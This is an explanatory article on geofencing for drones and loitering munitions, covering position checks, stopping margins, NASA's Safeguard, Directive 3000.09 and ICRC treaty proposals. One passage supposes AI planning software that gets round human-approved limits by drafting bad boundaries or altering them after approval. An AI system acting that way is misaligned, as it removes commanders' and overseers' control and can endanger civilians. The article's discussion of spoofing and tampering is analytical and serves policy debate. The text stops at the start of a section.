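# Geofencing of drones and loitering munitions, and its defeat by spoofing and modification

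## What a geofence does and what it would have to do for a weapon

A geofence is a stored geographic boundary that a machine checks its own position against, with a set response when the check fails. Manufacturers use geofences to keep small drones away from airports, prisons and power stations. For example, a camera drone placed beside a runway will not start its motors. Armed forces and treaty negotiators now want geographic limits on weapons too, including loitering munitions, which are expendable armed drones that can wait or search over an area before they strike. A commander might approve attacks within a ten-kilometre square for two hours one afternoon. The munition must then not explode outside that square or outside those two hours.

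The two limits look much the same on a map, but a failure is far more serious for the munition. A camera drone whose limit fails enters restricted airspace, which is dangerous near a runway but usually ends with the owner recovering the drone. If the munition's limit fails, its warhead can go off among people whom nobody authorised it to attack. Unlike most camera drones, the munition also flies where an enemy has every reason to interfere with it.

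Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states have acquired. Most makers advertise a human operator who approves each strike over a radio link and can call it off. Bode and Watts argue that longer range, longer waiting times and sensor-based targeting nonetheless make it less certain where, when and against whom the weapon will use force, and they want states to control where and for how long it operates. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, contends that jamming in Ukraine cuts the operator's link so often that approval of each strike cannot be the main safeguard. A boundary and a time limit loaded onto the aircraft before launch need no link.

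Official texts already call for geographic limits on weapons. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, a weapon must complete its attacks within a "timeframe and geographic area" that match what its commander and operator intended, and otherwise break off or seek the operator's input. US Senator Gallego (2026), worried about a rapid rewrite of the directive that a presidential memorandum ordered in June, listed geographic limits among the things it secures. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a new treaty to limit geographic scope. The *Rolling text* (2025), drafted by a United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), includes a measure to confine such weapons to a "defined perimeter", but it has no legal force. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal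 rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that the states that met in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Neither the directive nor the draft specifies how a weapon should determine that it is inside its area.

### The five parts

Every geofence, civil or military, has a boundary, an estimate of the vehicle's position, a comparison between the two, a response, and hardware that carries out the response.

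A geofence can be a keep-in boundary, which the machine must stay inside, or a keep-out boundary, which surrounds an area it must stay out of. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, by Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd (2021), gives the zones of the Chinese drone maker DJI as an example of keep-out fences, and a NASA system called Safeguard as an example of both kinds. Some boundaries are fixed in a database, and others are created during the flight. They can be three-dimensional, such as a sphere around another aircraft. *DesCert* (2022) describes a test mission with ArduCopter, a widely used open-source autopilot, which had two keep-in fences. One was a cylinder with a maximum height and a maximum distance from the centre, and the other was a polygon of arbitrary shape. A weapon's approved area, meaning the area in which a responsible human has authorised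 it to attack, is a keep-in boundary with time limits. Planners may set keep-out areas inside it, for example around a hospital.

A drone mostly relies on global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, for its position. An onboard receiver computes the drone's position from the satellites' signals, which are so faint by the time they reach the ground that they can be jammed or spoofed. Jamming drowns the signals in radio noise so that the receiver cannot compute a position, and designers can plan for this loss. Successful spoofing is harder to plan for because it replaces the signals with counterfeits, and the receiver computes a false position that looks valid.

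Comparing an aircraft's position with a boundary is a geometric calculation that computers do quickly and well, but it needs more than a point and a line. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026), a paper on software that monitors a running system, gives the example of a four-cornered polygon that an autonomous aircraft may not leave. The inputs are latitude, longitude, height, speed along three axes, and separate figures for the horizontal and vertical accuracy of the position fix. Speed matters because a fast aircraft that reacts only at the line will cross it. Accuracy matters because an aircraft whose fix may be thirty metres out could be on either side of a line that appears to be ten metres away.

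The designer decides what happens after a failed check. Vagal and colleagues list a warning to the pilot, a forced landing and a cut to the rotors. Safeguard nests its responses, with a warning layer outside a termination layer. The choice is harder for a munition. It can turn back if it has the fuel and still has a usable position to navigate by. It can destroy itself, which endangers anyone underneath. Or it can fly on with a warhead that cannot go off.

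That last response acts on the warhead's safety mechanism rather than on a motor or rudder. Arming makes a warhead able to explode, and detonation is the explosion itself. Until a munition arms, its safety mechanism is meant to stop a knock or a crash from setting off the main charge. Once it has armed, impact or some other trigger can do so. In location-bound arming, the warhead can arm only while the position check places the weapon inside the approved area. This design depends less on the airframe than an ordinary geofence does, because the limit holds as long as the warhead stays inert, even if wind or a broken control surface carries the munition over the line. However, unless the design also accounts for where the weapon is heading, a munition that arms just inside the edge can come down just outside it, a problem that camera drones don't have.

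### Two ways to be wrong

A location check on a weapon can wrongly let it arm outside the approved area (a wrongful permit) or wrongly keep it from arming inside the area (a wrongful block). Civil geofences can fail in similar ways, which Vagal and colleagues attribute to how the boundary is drawn. A no-fly zone larger than the site it protects keeps drones out of places where they may lawfully fly, and one that is too small lets them stray into places where they may not.

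Designers can reduce wrongful permits by accepting more wrongful blocks. Suppose the approved area is a square with sides of length L, and the weapon's estimate of its position is never wrong by more than a distance E. Pulling the stored line inward by E on every side rules out wrongful permits and leaves a square of area (L − 2E)² in which the weapon can arm. For the ten-kilometre box, an error of 50 metres removes about 2 of the 100 square kilometres, an error of 500 metres removes 19, and an error of two kilometres removes 64. At five kilometres, no area is left. The weapon is wrongly blocked in the area removed. The method also depends on how well the designer knows E, which engineers can measure for natural errors but not for spoofing, because the spoofer chooses the size of the error.

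Different parties prefer different margins. A company that sells camera drones gets complaints from customers who are wrongly blocked, such as a farmer whose field lies under an approach path. Incursions affect the company less directly, because most of them harm nobody and because, as Vagal and colleagues note, entering a no-fly zone is in many countries a crime by the operator. The company therefore has a commercial incentive to loosen the fence, although one bad collision could reverse that incentive.

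A commander has stronger reasons to resent a block, because a munition that stays inert over an enemy gun leaves the gun firing. The glossary of the Department of Defense's directive reflects this, defining minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. The definition expressly rules out reading this as a demand for the lowest possible risk, which an army could achieve by never attacking. Commanders also care about wrongful permits, which can kill their own troops and for which they may be held legally responsible, but they will accept some risk of them in exchange for a weapon that works.

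For a civilian living a kilometre outside the box, the weighting is nearly the reverse. A wrongful permit may be fatal, while a wrongful block does no harm unless the weapon belonged to the army defending the village, though a munition that falls inert still contains explosive and so poses some danger. The fence does not protect a civilian inside the box, because a location check doesn't limit what the weapon attacks there. This is presumably why the UN draft couples its perimeter with a restriction to military objects. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The drones could hunt them one by one without leaving their assigned area, and it would remain doubtful whether any human had approved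 those targets.

The disagreement is sharpest when the weapon has no position fix. If the warhead stays inert without one, anyone with a jammer can block legitimate strikes across a whole front, but if it is allowed to arm anyway, jamming removes the limit. Carey favors caution. The weapon would drop to its most restrictive mode when it crosses a boundary or its time window expires, and it should not operate autonomously in an area where its position is too uncertain. An army that loses half its strikes to jamming may soon abandon this approach.

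### Four sources of failure

The most familiar failures are accidental. Vagal and colleagues name badly drawn fences, faults in the satellite receiver, bad weather and malfunctioning actuators, the motors and servos that move the aircraft. A mistyped coordinate is another example. Because nobody intends these failures, they do not adapt to defences, and engineers can test for them, estimate how often they occur and add margins. Carey's argument is strongest for failures of this kind. Inertial navigation, which works out position by adding up measured accelerations and turns from a known start, needs no outside signal, so it keeps working when GPS is jammed. It drifts, but engineers can characterise the drift and withhold certification where it would exceed what the area can tolerate. Carey's essay covers lost signals and drift but not counterfeit signals, against which a figure for normal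 drift is not enough.

An enemy outside the weapon does adapt. Directive 3000.09 calls for testing against "adaptive adversaries" and lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyber-attack among the causes of failure, alongside human error. Enemies will mostly want to make the geofence block strikes it should allow, or to divert the weapon. They can harm civilians without intending to. A false position that draws a munition away from an air base may leave it over a town while its own check still places it inside the permitted area.

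The weapon's own operator poses a different problem, because the operator has the weapon, the software that loads it and often the authority to set the boundary. Owners of DJI drones have removed the limits on their aircraft, and a soldier who can see a target 300 metres beyond the boundary has a stronger motive than most hobbyists. An operator can defeat the check itself or enter a larger area. In the second case, the geofence works as designed but no longer imposes a meaningful limit. The directive's requirement for anti-tamper mechanisms refers to "unauthorized parties", a phrase that fits a thief or a hacker better than the crew. For its own commanders, the Department of Defense relies mainly on rules, including one against modifying certain weapons to operate outside set policies without specific approval. Carey would add a record of who set each boundary, when they set it and when it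 expires. After a strike, investigators could use this record to find out who had enlarged the area.

Planning software is the newest of the four. Just Security reports that Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI systems that "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions", and that it is unclear where these fall in the Pentagon's definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that software that runs the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. Such software could defeat a location limit without modifying the weapon, either by drafting a bad boundary that a human approves without checking it properly or by changing a good one after approval. The UN draft addresses the second danger with a measure that would bar the system from significantly modifying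 its mission parameters without human intervention.

The first danger is harder to write a rule for. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying pieces of the battlefield and would welcome machine-drafted maps, provided that humans make the decisions. But in the same essay, Carey dismisses approving machine-chosen targets in a few seconds as "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". Carey replies that commanders can make the pieces of map large enough to review with care. That may be true on a quiet front, but Carey also writes that the right setting for a swarm can change "block by block and hour by hour", and a staff that redraws its map that often will again have to approve it quickly.

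How reliably location-bound arming can confine an autonomous weapon to an area that humans approved depends on which of four things it can withstand: accident, an enemy, the operator and the planning software. Protection against one does little to protect against the others. For example, a receiver that no enemy can spoof will still correctly place the munition inside a boundary that the operator should not have drawn.

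## How armed forces and the law set geographic limits on attacks

Armies already draw many lines that a weapon could check its position against. US doctrine uses the term "fire support coordination measures" for the lines and areas that govern shelling and bombing. The manual *Joint Fire Support* (JP 3-09) divides them into permissive measures, which let units attack with less prior consultation, and restrictive measures, which forbid attacks or attach conditions to them. The main purpose of both kinds is to let guns and aircraft fire quickly without hitting their own side, but they also serve to protect civilians.

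### Orders on a map

A kill box is a permissive measure, a three-dimensional area in which aircrews may attack targets without checking back with the headquarters that set it up. The commander whom the other forces are supporting, often the land commander, establishes it. A "blue" kill box allows attacks only from the air, while a "purple" one also allows artillery and rocket fire. In both, a pilot must still identify the target as hostile, follow the rules of engagement and weigh the harm to civilians, and any no-fire area within the box stays in force. Planners usually assemble kill boxes from a worldwide grid whose smallest cells measure five minutes of latitude by five of longitude, or about nine kilometres from north to south. Each box has a start and an end time. The headquarters that established it can close it early, but must then tell every unit that might be using it.

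A land or amphibious commander draws the fire support coordination line across the map some way ahead of the troops. Anyone who wants to attack a target on the near side must first coordinate with that commander. For targets on the far side, attackers coordinate with whichever commanders the attack affects, though in exceptional circumstances they may attack even if they cannot reach those commanders. The line moves as the troops advance. Aircrews plan hours ahead, so the commander has to give notice of a move. Otherwise, an aircraft already in the air may still be using the old line.

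No-fire areas are the strictest of these measures. The responsible commander draws one around, for example, a refugee camp or a hidden reconnaissance team, and nobody may fire into it or let the effects of their fire reach it. Doctrine allows two exceptions. The headquarters that established the area can approve a particular mission, and a unit attacked from inside the area can return fire with the minimum force needed to defend itself.

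In ground tactics, an engagement area is an area that a commander chooses in order to trap an enemy force there and destroy it with every available weapon. The commander gives each unit a sector and decides which event will trigger the firing. If the enemy takes another road, the commander shifts the fight to an alternative area.

All four are orders to people. A howitzer fires wherever its crew points it, and a bomb has no record of the kill box it was released over. Software such as AFATDS, the US Army's artillery command system, helps by comparing a requested target with the stored measures and flagging conflicts, but a soldier decides how to respond.

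A no-strike list can fail badly when nobody checks a target against it. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the US military's no-strike list. US Central Command's investigation found that the crew had taken off early without the list. When their targeting system directed them to an open field, they chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description they had received. About a minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that they matched an entry on the list. A computer could have made that match almost instantly. The attack is a strong argument for building geographic limits into machines, at least for fixed sites that an army has already agreed not to hit.

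### From an order to mission data

The Harpy, a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries, has had a kind of area limit since the 1990s. Its crew designates an area before launch, and the munition flies there, circles and searches for radar transmissions of the kinds it is programmed to attack. When it detects one, it dives on the source without a human approving the individual target. According to public descriptions, it can break off its attack and resume searching if the radar switches off, and it destroys itself if it finds nothing before its flight time runs out.

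In his book *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compared the Harpy with an American anti-radar missile, the HARM. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so whoever fires it must know of a particular radar to target. The Harpy can search for two and a half hours, so its crew need only expect radars to appear. US policy draws the same distinction. The glossary of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 excludes "a general class of targets" from specific target groups. A weapon sent to find any radar of a certain type is therefore autonomous under the directive, while a homing missile fired at a chosen radar is only semi-autonomous.

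Converting the original order into mission data removes much of its content. A kill box has conditions that a pilot must apply, such as identifying the target and considering who is nearby, while the Harpy receives an area, a flight plan and a description of radar signals. A headquarters can close a kill box by radio and expect pilots to leave it, but the Harpy is a fire-and-forget weapon, so a commander cannot withdraw approval after launch.

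A search area is also a weaker limit than location-bound arming, because it determines only where the munition looks for targets. A passive radar seeker measures a signal's direction much better than its distance, so a munition well inside its search area may detect a radar outside it. Unless something else limits how far the munition can follow the signal, it may leave the area during the attack. Designers could add a location check at the moment of arming, but setting a search area does not by itself add one.

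### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* required weapons to complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. The January 2023 edition added that the geographic area must also be consistent with those intentions. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, described the new edition as the directive's first major update.

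The requirement appears twice in the 2023 text. The policy section requires tests, training and doctrine together to give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon will stay within its time and area limits. The requirement appears again in the rules for senior review, which most new autonomous weapons must pass. Before formal development starts, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the Department of Defense has a design meant to keep the weapon within those limits. The checklist for fielding, the step at which troops receive the weapon, does not mention area or timeframe. It requires realistic tests against enemy action, which ought to cover both limits, but a reviewer could complete the checklist without specifically asking how far the weapon strayed.

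Senior review does not apply to certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, but the waiver does not remove the general policy on area and time. The directive does not cover mines or unarmed drones.

A munition that cannot stay within its limits and has lost its radio link can only terminate the engagement, because it cannot receive input from its operator. The text does not specify whether terminating an engagement means flying home, crashing in a field or making the warhead safe. It also does not require the weapon to store a boundary. A short-range missile could meet the requirement by running out of fuel, and a homing weapon could meet it through firing procedures that leave only the chosen targets in view when its seeker switches on.

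The condition "if unable to do so" works only if the munition can detect that it is unable to comply. A munition that has lost its position can detect this, but one with a false position that looks valid cannot, and it will continue the attack. The directive addresses this case only indirectly, through its requirements for testing against enemy countermeasures and for AI that resists spoofing.

The directive sets no maximum size for the area, which only has to be "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A commander who intends to search a whole province can do so and still comply with this clause. Any limit would have to come from other parts of the directive, including the law of war and the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised both editions for not making clear what level is appropriate or who decides, and objected that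 the 2023 text drops the word "shall", which signals an obligation.

The 2023 edition of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to rewrite it and ordered a review every year after that, as CSIS reported. The directive is central to an argument in Washington over whether the government has adequate guardrails for using AI in bombing, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A Senate panel has also tried to write its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The department can add or remove the words "geographic area" when it revises its policy, which is one reason campaigners want the limit in a treaty.

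### The case for a limit in law

The fullest legal argument for area limits is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025 and reissued that December. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires the people who plan an attack to judge whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. When they use an autonomous weapon, they do not know what will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen, so they cannot make these judgments about a particular target as they would with an ordinary weapon.

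The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge every strike the weapon could make "throughout the entire area and during the whole period" in which it is active. It treats the attack as beginning when a human activates the weapon, because no one can make the assessment after that, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. On that reading, the area and time window determine what the commander must assess, and if they are too large, an honest assessment is impossible.

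The ICRC wants to combine geographic limits on autonomous weapons with several others. The weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. They should operate only where no civilians are present, for a limited time and with a limited number of strikes. A human should be able to supervise them and switch them off, and where that is not feasible they should destroy or neutralise themselves. The ICRC gives no figures for these limits. It notes that most existing autonomous weapons already operate under similar ones, because many are fixed in place and almost all have a human supervisor, but it lists loitering munitions among the developments eroding this practice.

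According to the ICRC, a technical feature such as a mechanism that deactivates the weapon does not by itself meet a commander's duty to take all feasible precautions. The ICRC says commanders must also understand how the weapon reacts to deception. It compares this to GPS-guided bombs, whose users need to know how the guidance works to judge whether an attack is lawful when the enemy is spoofing GPS. A commander who knew that spoofing was common in an area and trusted the munition's geofence anyway would have a hard time defending that decision.

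*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), written jointly by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, groups the means of human control into limits on the weapon's parameters, such as its targets, area and running time; controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out; and supervision by an operator. Laura Bruun's 2024 report for SIPRI found growing support among states for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Geographic limits belong in the second tier. States agree more readily that such limits are useful than on whether existing law already requires them.

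In 2023 the members of the United Nations expert group accepted by consensus that states should limit the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation "when necessary", which leaves each state to decide when that is. The group then received a mandate, quoted by the United Nations (2025), to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. Its draft included the "defined perimeter" alongside a broader demand for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as quoted by ThePrint. At a meeting before the March 2026 session, some participants complained that the draft had lost earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. That omission matters because a perimeter does little to limit attacks if the weapon does not reliably stay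 inside it.

Even so, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft grew from more than 40 at the start of the March session to more than 70 at its close, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting. During the group's closing discussions, Turkey called the elements "a solid basis" for work under a future mandate, according to a United Nations transcript. The decision on the mandate fell to the review conference, which Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference* listed for 16 to 20 November. The states agreed to proceed by consensus there, so any one of them can block a binding geographic limit.

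Several military powers resist area limits set by others. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and India has called a binding treaty premature. These positions do not reject area limits themselves, and the American directive contains one.

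The argument against a universal numerical limit is reasonable. A cap of 100 square kilometres would be tighter than necessary for a weapon used against warships on empty ocean, but far too loose for one used against trucks in a city. An enemy who knew the cap could also plan around it. But a standard that depends wholly on the commander's intentions is very hard for an outsider to check, and the commander will be setting it under pressure to win a battle. A treaty could avoid a universal number and still require each state to set an area before launch, record it and justify it afterwards. The ICRC's proposal, which has no numbers either, is compatible with that approach.

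### How much can change inside the area

Supporters of area limits often say they preserve human judgment, because a person studies the area and approves attacks within it, and the weapon carries out that decision. This works only as long as the area still resembles what the person studied. The ICRC says changes are more likely and larger in scale when the area is larger, the operation is longer and the situation is more dynamic.

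A simple model shows how the risk that the commander's information becomes outdated grows with area and time. Suppose that events which would have changed the commander's mind, such as a bus of evacuees stopping beside a target, occur at random at an average rate of r per square kilometre per hour. Over an area A and a time T, the expected number of events is r × A × T, and the probability that none occurs is e^(−rAT). At a rate of one event per 100 square kilometres per hour, a ten-kilometre square and a two-hour window give an expected number of two and about a 14 per cent chance of none. For a five-kilometre square and half an hour, the expected number falls to one eighth and the chance of none rises to about 88 per cent.

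The rate here is hypothetical, and real events cluster. One artillery barrage can cause a whole village to flee by road. But traffic alone can make a large difference. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour crosses the ten-kilometre square in 12 minutes, so the vehicles on a through road may be replaced ten times in two hours.

The model also helps explain why the ICRC wants several limits at once. Shrinking the box reduces A, and shortening the time window reduces T. Restricting the weapon to warships or military radars, or keeping it away from civilians, reduces r, because fewer events in the area would make a strike wrong. A cap on strikes matters because an army could otherwise cover a province with small boxes, each with its own munition, and face about the same total number of surprises as with one large box. Supervision is the only one of these limits that lets somebody respond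 to a surprise after launch, but jamming can prevent it.

The Harpy is close to the best case for an area limit because a military radar is still a military target an hour later. The ICRC accepts that when an army sends loitering weapons against radars as part of a wider assault on an air-defence system, it may weigh the military advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. The expected harm to civilians is more likely to change. Many air-defence radars are mobile, and if a crew drives one into the courtyard of an apartment block within the permitted area, the proportionality assessment changes but the munition still detects the same signal. A commander who approved the area that morning, assuming the radars stood in open fields, has not assessed whether a strike beside the apartment block would be proportionate.

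Human approval of an attack becomes outdated faster when the targets are trucks. The ICRC describes a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could also trigger it. A person could still make a meaningful decision about a short stretch of road under continuous observation for the next five minutes, which is roughly how long a HARM is in the air. If the approval covers a whole district for an afternoon, the person is relying on a prediction of who will be driving there.

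## How a drone checks its position against a boundary

An aircraft's computer usually stores a boundary as a polygon, a list of corner points joined in order by straight edges. To check whether the aircraft is inside, the software extends an imaginary ray in any direction from the aircraft's estimated position and counts the edges the ray crosses. The estimated position is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. This works because the far end of the ray is always outside the polygon, and each crossing switches between inside and outside.

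An area with corners at (0,0), (10,0), (10,6), (5,3) and (0,6), measured in kilometres east and north of a reference point, is a rectangle with a triangular notch in its northern side. A ray due east from (5,2) crosses the boundary once, on the eastern edge at (10,2), so the point is inside. A ray due east from (5,4) crosses it twice, on the sloping side of the notch at about (6.7,4) and on the eastern edge at (10,4), so that point is outside, in the notch.

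For each edge, the software first checks whether one end lies north of the ray and the other does not. If so, it calculates how far east the edge meets the ray, using x = x₁ + (y − y₁)(x₂ − x₁)/(y₂ − y₁), where y is the drone's northing and (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are the ends of the edge. It counts the edge if x is greater than the drone's easting. The first check matters when a ray passes exactly through a corner. A ray running east from (2,3), which is inside, touches the tip of the notch at (5,3). Both edges that meet there pass the check, so the total is three. Counting the tip as one crossing would give a total of two and the wrong answer.

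A circular boundary is simpler to check, because the software only has to compare the drone's distance from the centre with the radius. But a circle fits an irregular site badly, as Vagal and colleagues point out.

Even a calculation this short can go wrong in software. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe formal proofs of many of the functions in NASA's Safeguard geofence, including the one that decides whether a ray crosses an edge. The proofs assume unlimited numerical precision, but a flight computer rounds, so the team ran the code on 500 polygons with 200 points each. Wherever it disagreed with the proved version, they checked that the point lay very close to an edge. Errors that small hardly matter to a drone whose position is uncertain by several metres.

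A floor and a ceiling turn the polygon into a solid, and a start and an end time limit when it applies. The drone passes the check only if it is inside the polygon, between the two heights, within the time window and outside every keep-out area. Height is hard to check because the usual sources measure different things, as Xu (2018) explains in *EU H2020 GAUSS Project. Geo-Fencing Software System*. A satellite receiver gives height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, which can differ from height above sea level by tens of metres. A barometer infers height from air pressure, and building databases give height above the ground. A designer who sets a ceiling of 120 metres must specify which of these it refers to. Time is easier to check, since even a cheap quartz clock drifts by only a few seconds a day.

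### How much room an aircraft needs

To keep a moving aircraft inside, the response has to begin at some distance m before the line. For a multirotor, a drone that flies on several rotors and can brake to a standstill, that distance is:

m = vτ + v²/2a + kσ

The first term is the distance the drone covers at speed v during the delay τ, before it starts to brake. The second is its braking distance, v²/2a, because slowing to a stop at a steady rate a takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2. The third allows for error in the position estimate, where σ is the standard deviation of the error and the designer chooses k according to how cautious to be.

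A drone flying at 15 metres per second with a half-second delay travels 7.5 metres before it starts braking, and at 4 m/s² it needs another 28 metres to stop. With σ of 5 metres and k of 3, the allowance for position error adds 15 metres, which brings the margin to about 51 metres. At twice the speed the margin would be about 143 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If position errors follow a bell curve, setting k to 3 leaves roughly a 1 in 740 chance that the drone is more than 15 metres closer to the line than it appears to be. Errors that large are more common between tall buildings, where signals bounce off walls.

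Fixed-wing aircraft, including many loitering munitions, have to keep moving to stay in the air, so they must turn away instead of stopping. When an aircraft banks at an angle φ in level flight, its wings pull it sideways with an acceleration of g tan φ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Flying in a circle of radius R requires a sideways acceleration of v²/R, so R = v²/(g tan φ). An aircraft heading straight at the boundary gets closer by one full radius before it is flying parallel to the line. The turn radius therefore replaces the braking distance:

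m = vτ + v²/(g tan φ) + kσ

At 50 metres per second and 30 degrees of bank, the aircraft travels 50 metres during a one-second delay and turns with a radius of 442 metres. Adding the same 15-metre allowance for position error gives a total of about 507 metres. Banking at 60 degrees would cut the radius to 147 metres, but the wings would have to support twice the aircraft's weight.

Multirotors also brake by tilting. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a guide from the German regulator, gives their braking distance as half of v²/(g tan φ). So at the same speed v and tilt angle φ, turning away takes twice as much room as stopping.

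The multirotor's margin takes up about 4 per cent of the 45-square-kilometre notched area above, and the fixed-wing aircraft's takes up about 35 per cent. The fixed-wing aircraft also needs a circle nearly 900 metres across to wait in one place. A commander who wants to confine a drone to a single street or farm would have to choose a slower aircraft or accept that the fixed-wing one will fly outside the area.

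Wind blowing towards the boundary increases these distances. At 10 metres per second, it carries the fixed-wing aircraft in the example about 150 metres further during the turn and another 10 metres during the delay. Even after turning parallel to the boundary, the aircraft has to point slightly away from it to avoid drifting across.

If the drone responds by cutting its motors, the margin must also cover the distance it travels as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, a drone at height h keeps moving forward for √(2h/g) seconds. The 15-metre-per-second multirotor would travel 68 metres while falling from a height of 100 metres. This is more than twice its braking distance, so it could land outside the boundary even if the margin were large enough for braking.

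Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, measured two such falls. One drone travelled about 15 metres horizontally from a height of roughly 30 metres, and the other about 18 metres from 39. They compared these distances with a fall in still air and estimated that each knot of wind added about 0.57 metres for a drone falling from 30 metres. For a planned competition, they assumed a speed of about 5 metres per second and a 15-knot wind. They calculated that a drone would travel about 21 metres, including 8.6 metres due to wind, and set a 10-metre buffer for the wind's effects. The estimate is based on only two falls and attributes the whole difference from still air to wind, even though drag and slowing propellers also affected the distance.

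European aviation rules set aside separate space for a drone to recover or crash if it leaves its planned flight area. The *Volume planner instructions* from dipul, Germany's official drone platform, describe a tool that calculates the planned flight area, a "contingency volume" around it and a "ground risk buffer" beyond that. The drone should brake or turn in the contingency volume, and if it cannot, it should come down within the buffer. The UK CAA's *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area* notes that a fixed-wing aircraft's turn radius may partly determine the size of its contingency volume.

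Regulators also consider what lies beyond the flight area. *How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025), guidance from the Swiss aviation authority FOCA, generally requires "enhanced" containment when a crowd of about 20,000 or more is within a kilometre of the flight. An army could likewise require a more reliable boundary beside a town than beside a desert.

### NASA's independent geofence

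Most commercial geofences run on the autopilot's processor and use its sensors, so a single fault can disable both the autopilot and the geofence. Dill and colleagues cite an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter that stopped responding to commands during a test in August 2010 and entered protected airspace around Washington. *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, gives another example, an aircraft that flew away from Fort Huachuca in Arizona.

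NASA's Langley Research Center built Safeguard to work when the autopilot fails. It is a separate box with its own processor, power supply and navigation sensors, and the prototype weighed about a pound (450 grams), according to Tech Briefs. Before a flight, the operator loads the boundaries and a description of how the aircraft moves. During the flight, Safeguard needs no radio link and takes no data from the autopilot.

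Safeguard maintains three nested boundaries. The hard boundary is the limit the drone must never cross. The termination boundary is set back from it by ε, the furthest the drone could travel after losing power. The warning boundary is set back from the hard boundary by ρε, where the operator chooses ρ to be greater than one. At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can still turn the drone around. If the drone reaches the termination boundary anyway, Safeguard treats this as a loss of control by the autopilot and uses a separate circuit to end the flight. Both buffers widen as the drone speeds up.

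Safeguard also prevents takeoff until it has enough evidence that the drone is within its limits. *SAFEGUARD* (Dill, Young and Hayhurst, 2016) describes a design in which both output signals start in a "violation" state and change only when the system has that evidence, so a drone with no position fix cannot take off. The designers tested the position check in simulation with a million random points, one keep-in area and three keep-out areas, and it classified every point correctly.

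Safeguard uses two methods to detect violations, the ray-crossing test and winding numbers. The winding number method tracks a line from the drone to a point that moves once around the boundary. The line turns through a full circle if the drone is inside, and its turns cancel out if the drone is outside. Running both methods gives some protection against a programming mistake in either one, but none against a wrong position, which neither would detect.

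*SAFEGUARD*, a 2017 progress report by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes flight tests over the Langley campus. In one series, the team left Safeguard disconnected from the aircraft's controls and flew back and forth across a boundary to check its signals. They found no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, an eight-rotor drone flew at 8 metres per second towards a keep-out area above a road junction. The warning made it stop and back away. It approached twice more at lower speeds and got closer each time before the warning came, as designed. The team then simulated an autopilot that ignored the warning. Safeguard triggered a landing at the termination boundary, and the drone stayed out of the keep-out area. The team used a landing instead of a power cut to spare the aircraft.

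Geuther and colleagues cut the drone's power in flight. Two of their 48 flights, which totalled four hours, ended in real falls, and both times the drone came down inside the boundary. These are good results for small drones at low speed in light wind, but they are less informative about a munition flying at 50 metres per second, whose margin depends mostly on how it turns or glides. Safeguard works independently of the autopilot but still relies on the operator to load the boundary.

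### What the drone does next

The best response to a boundary breach may not work after the drone loses its position fix, because that response may depend on the fix.

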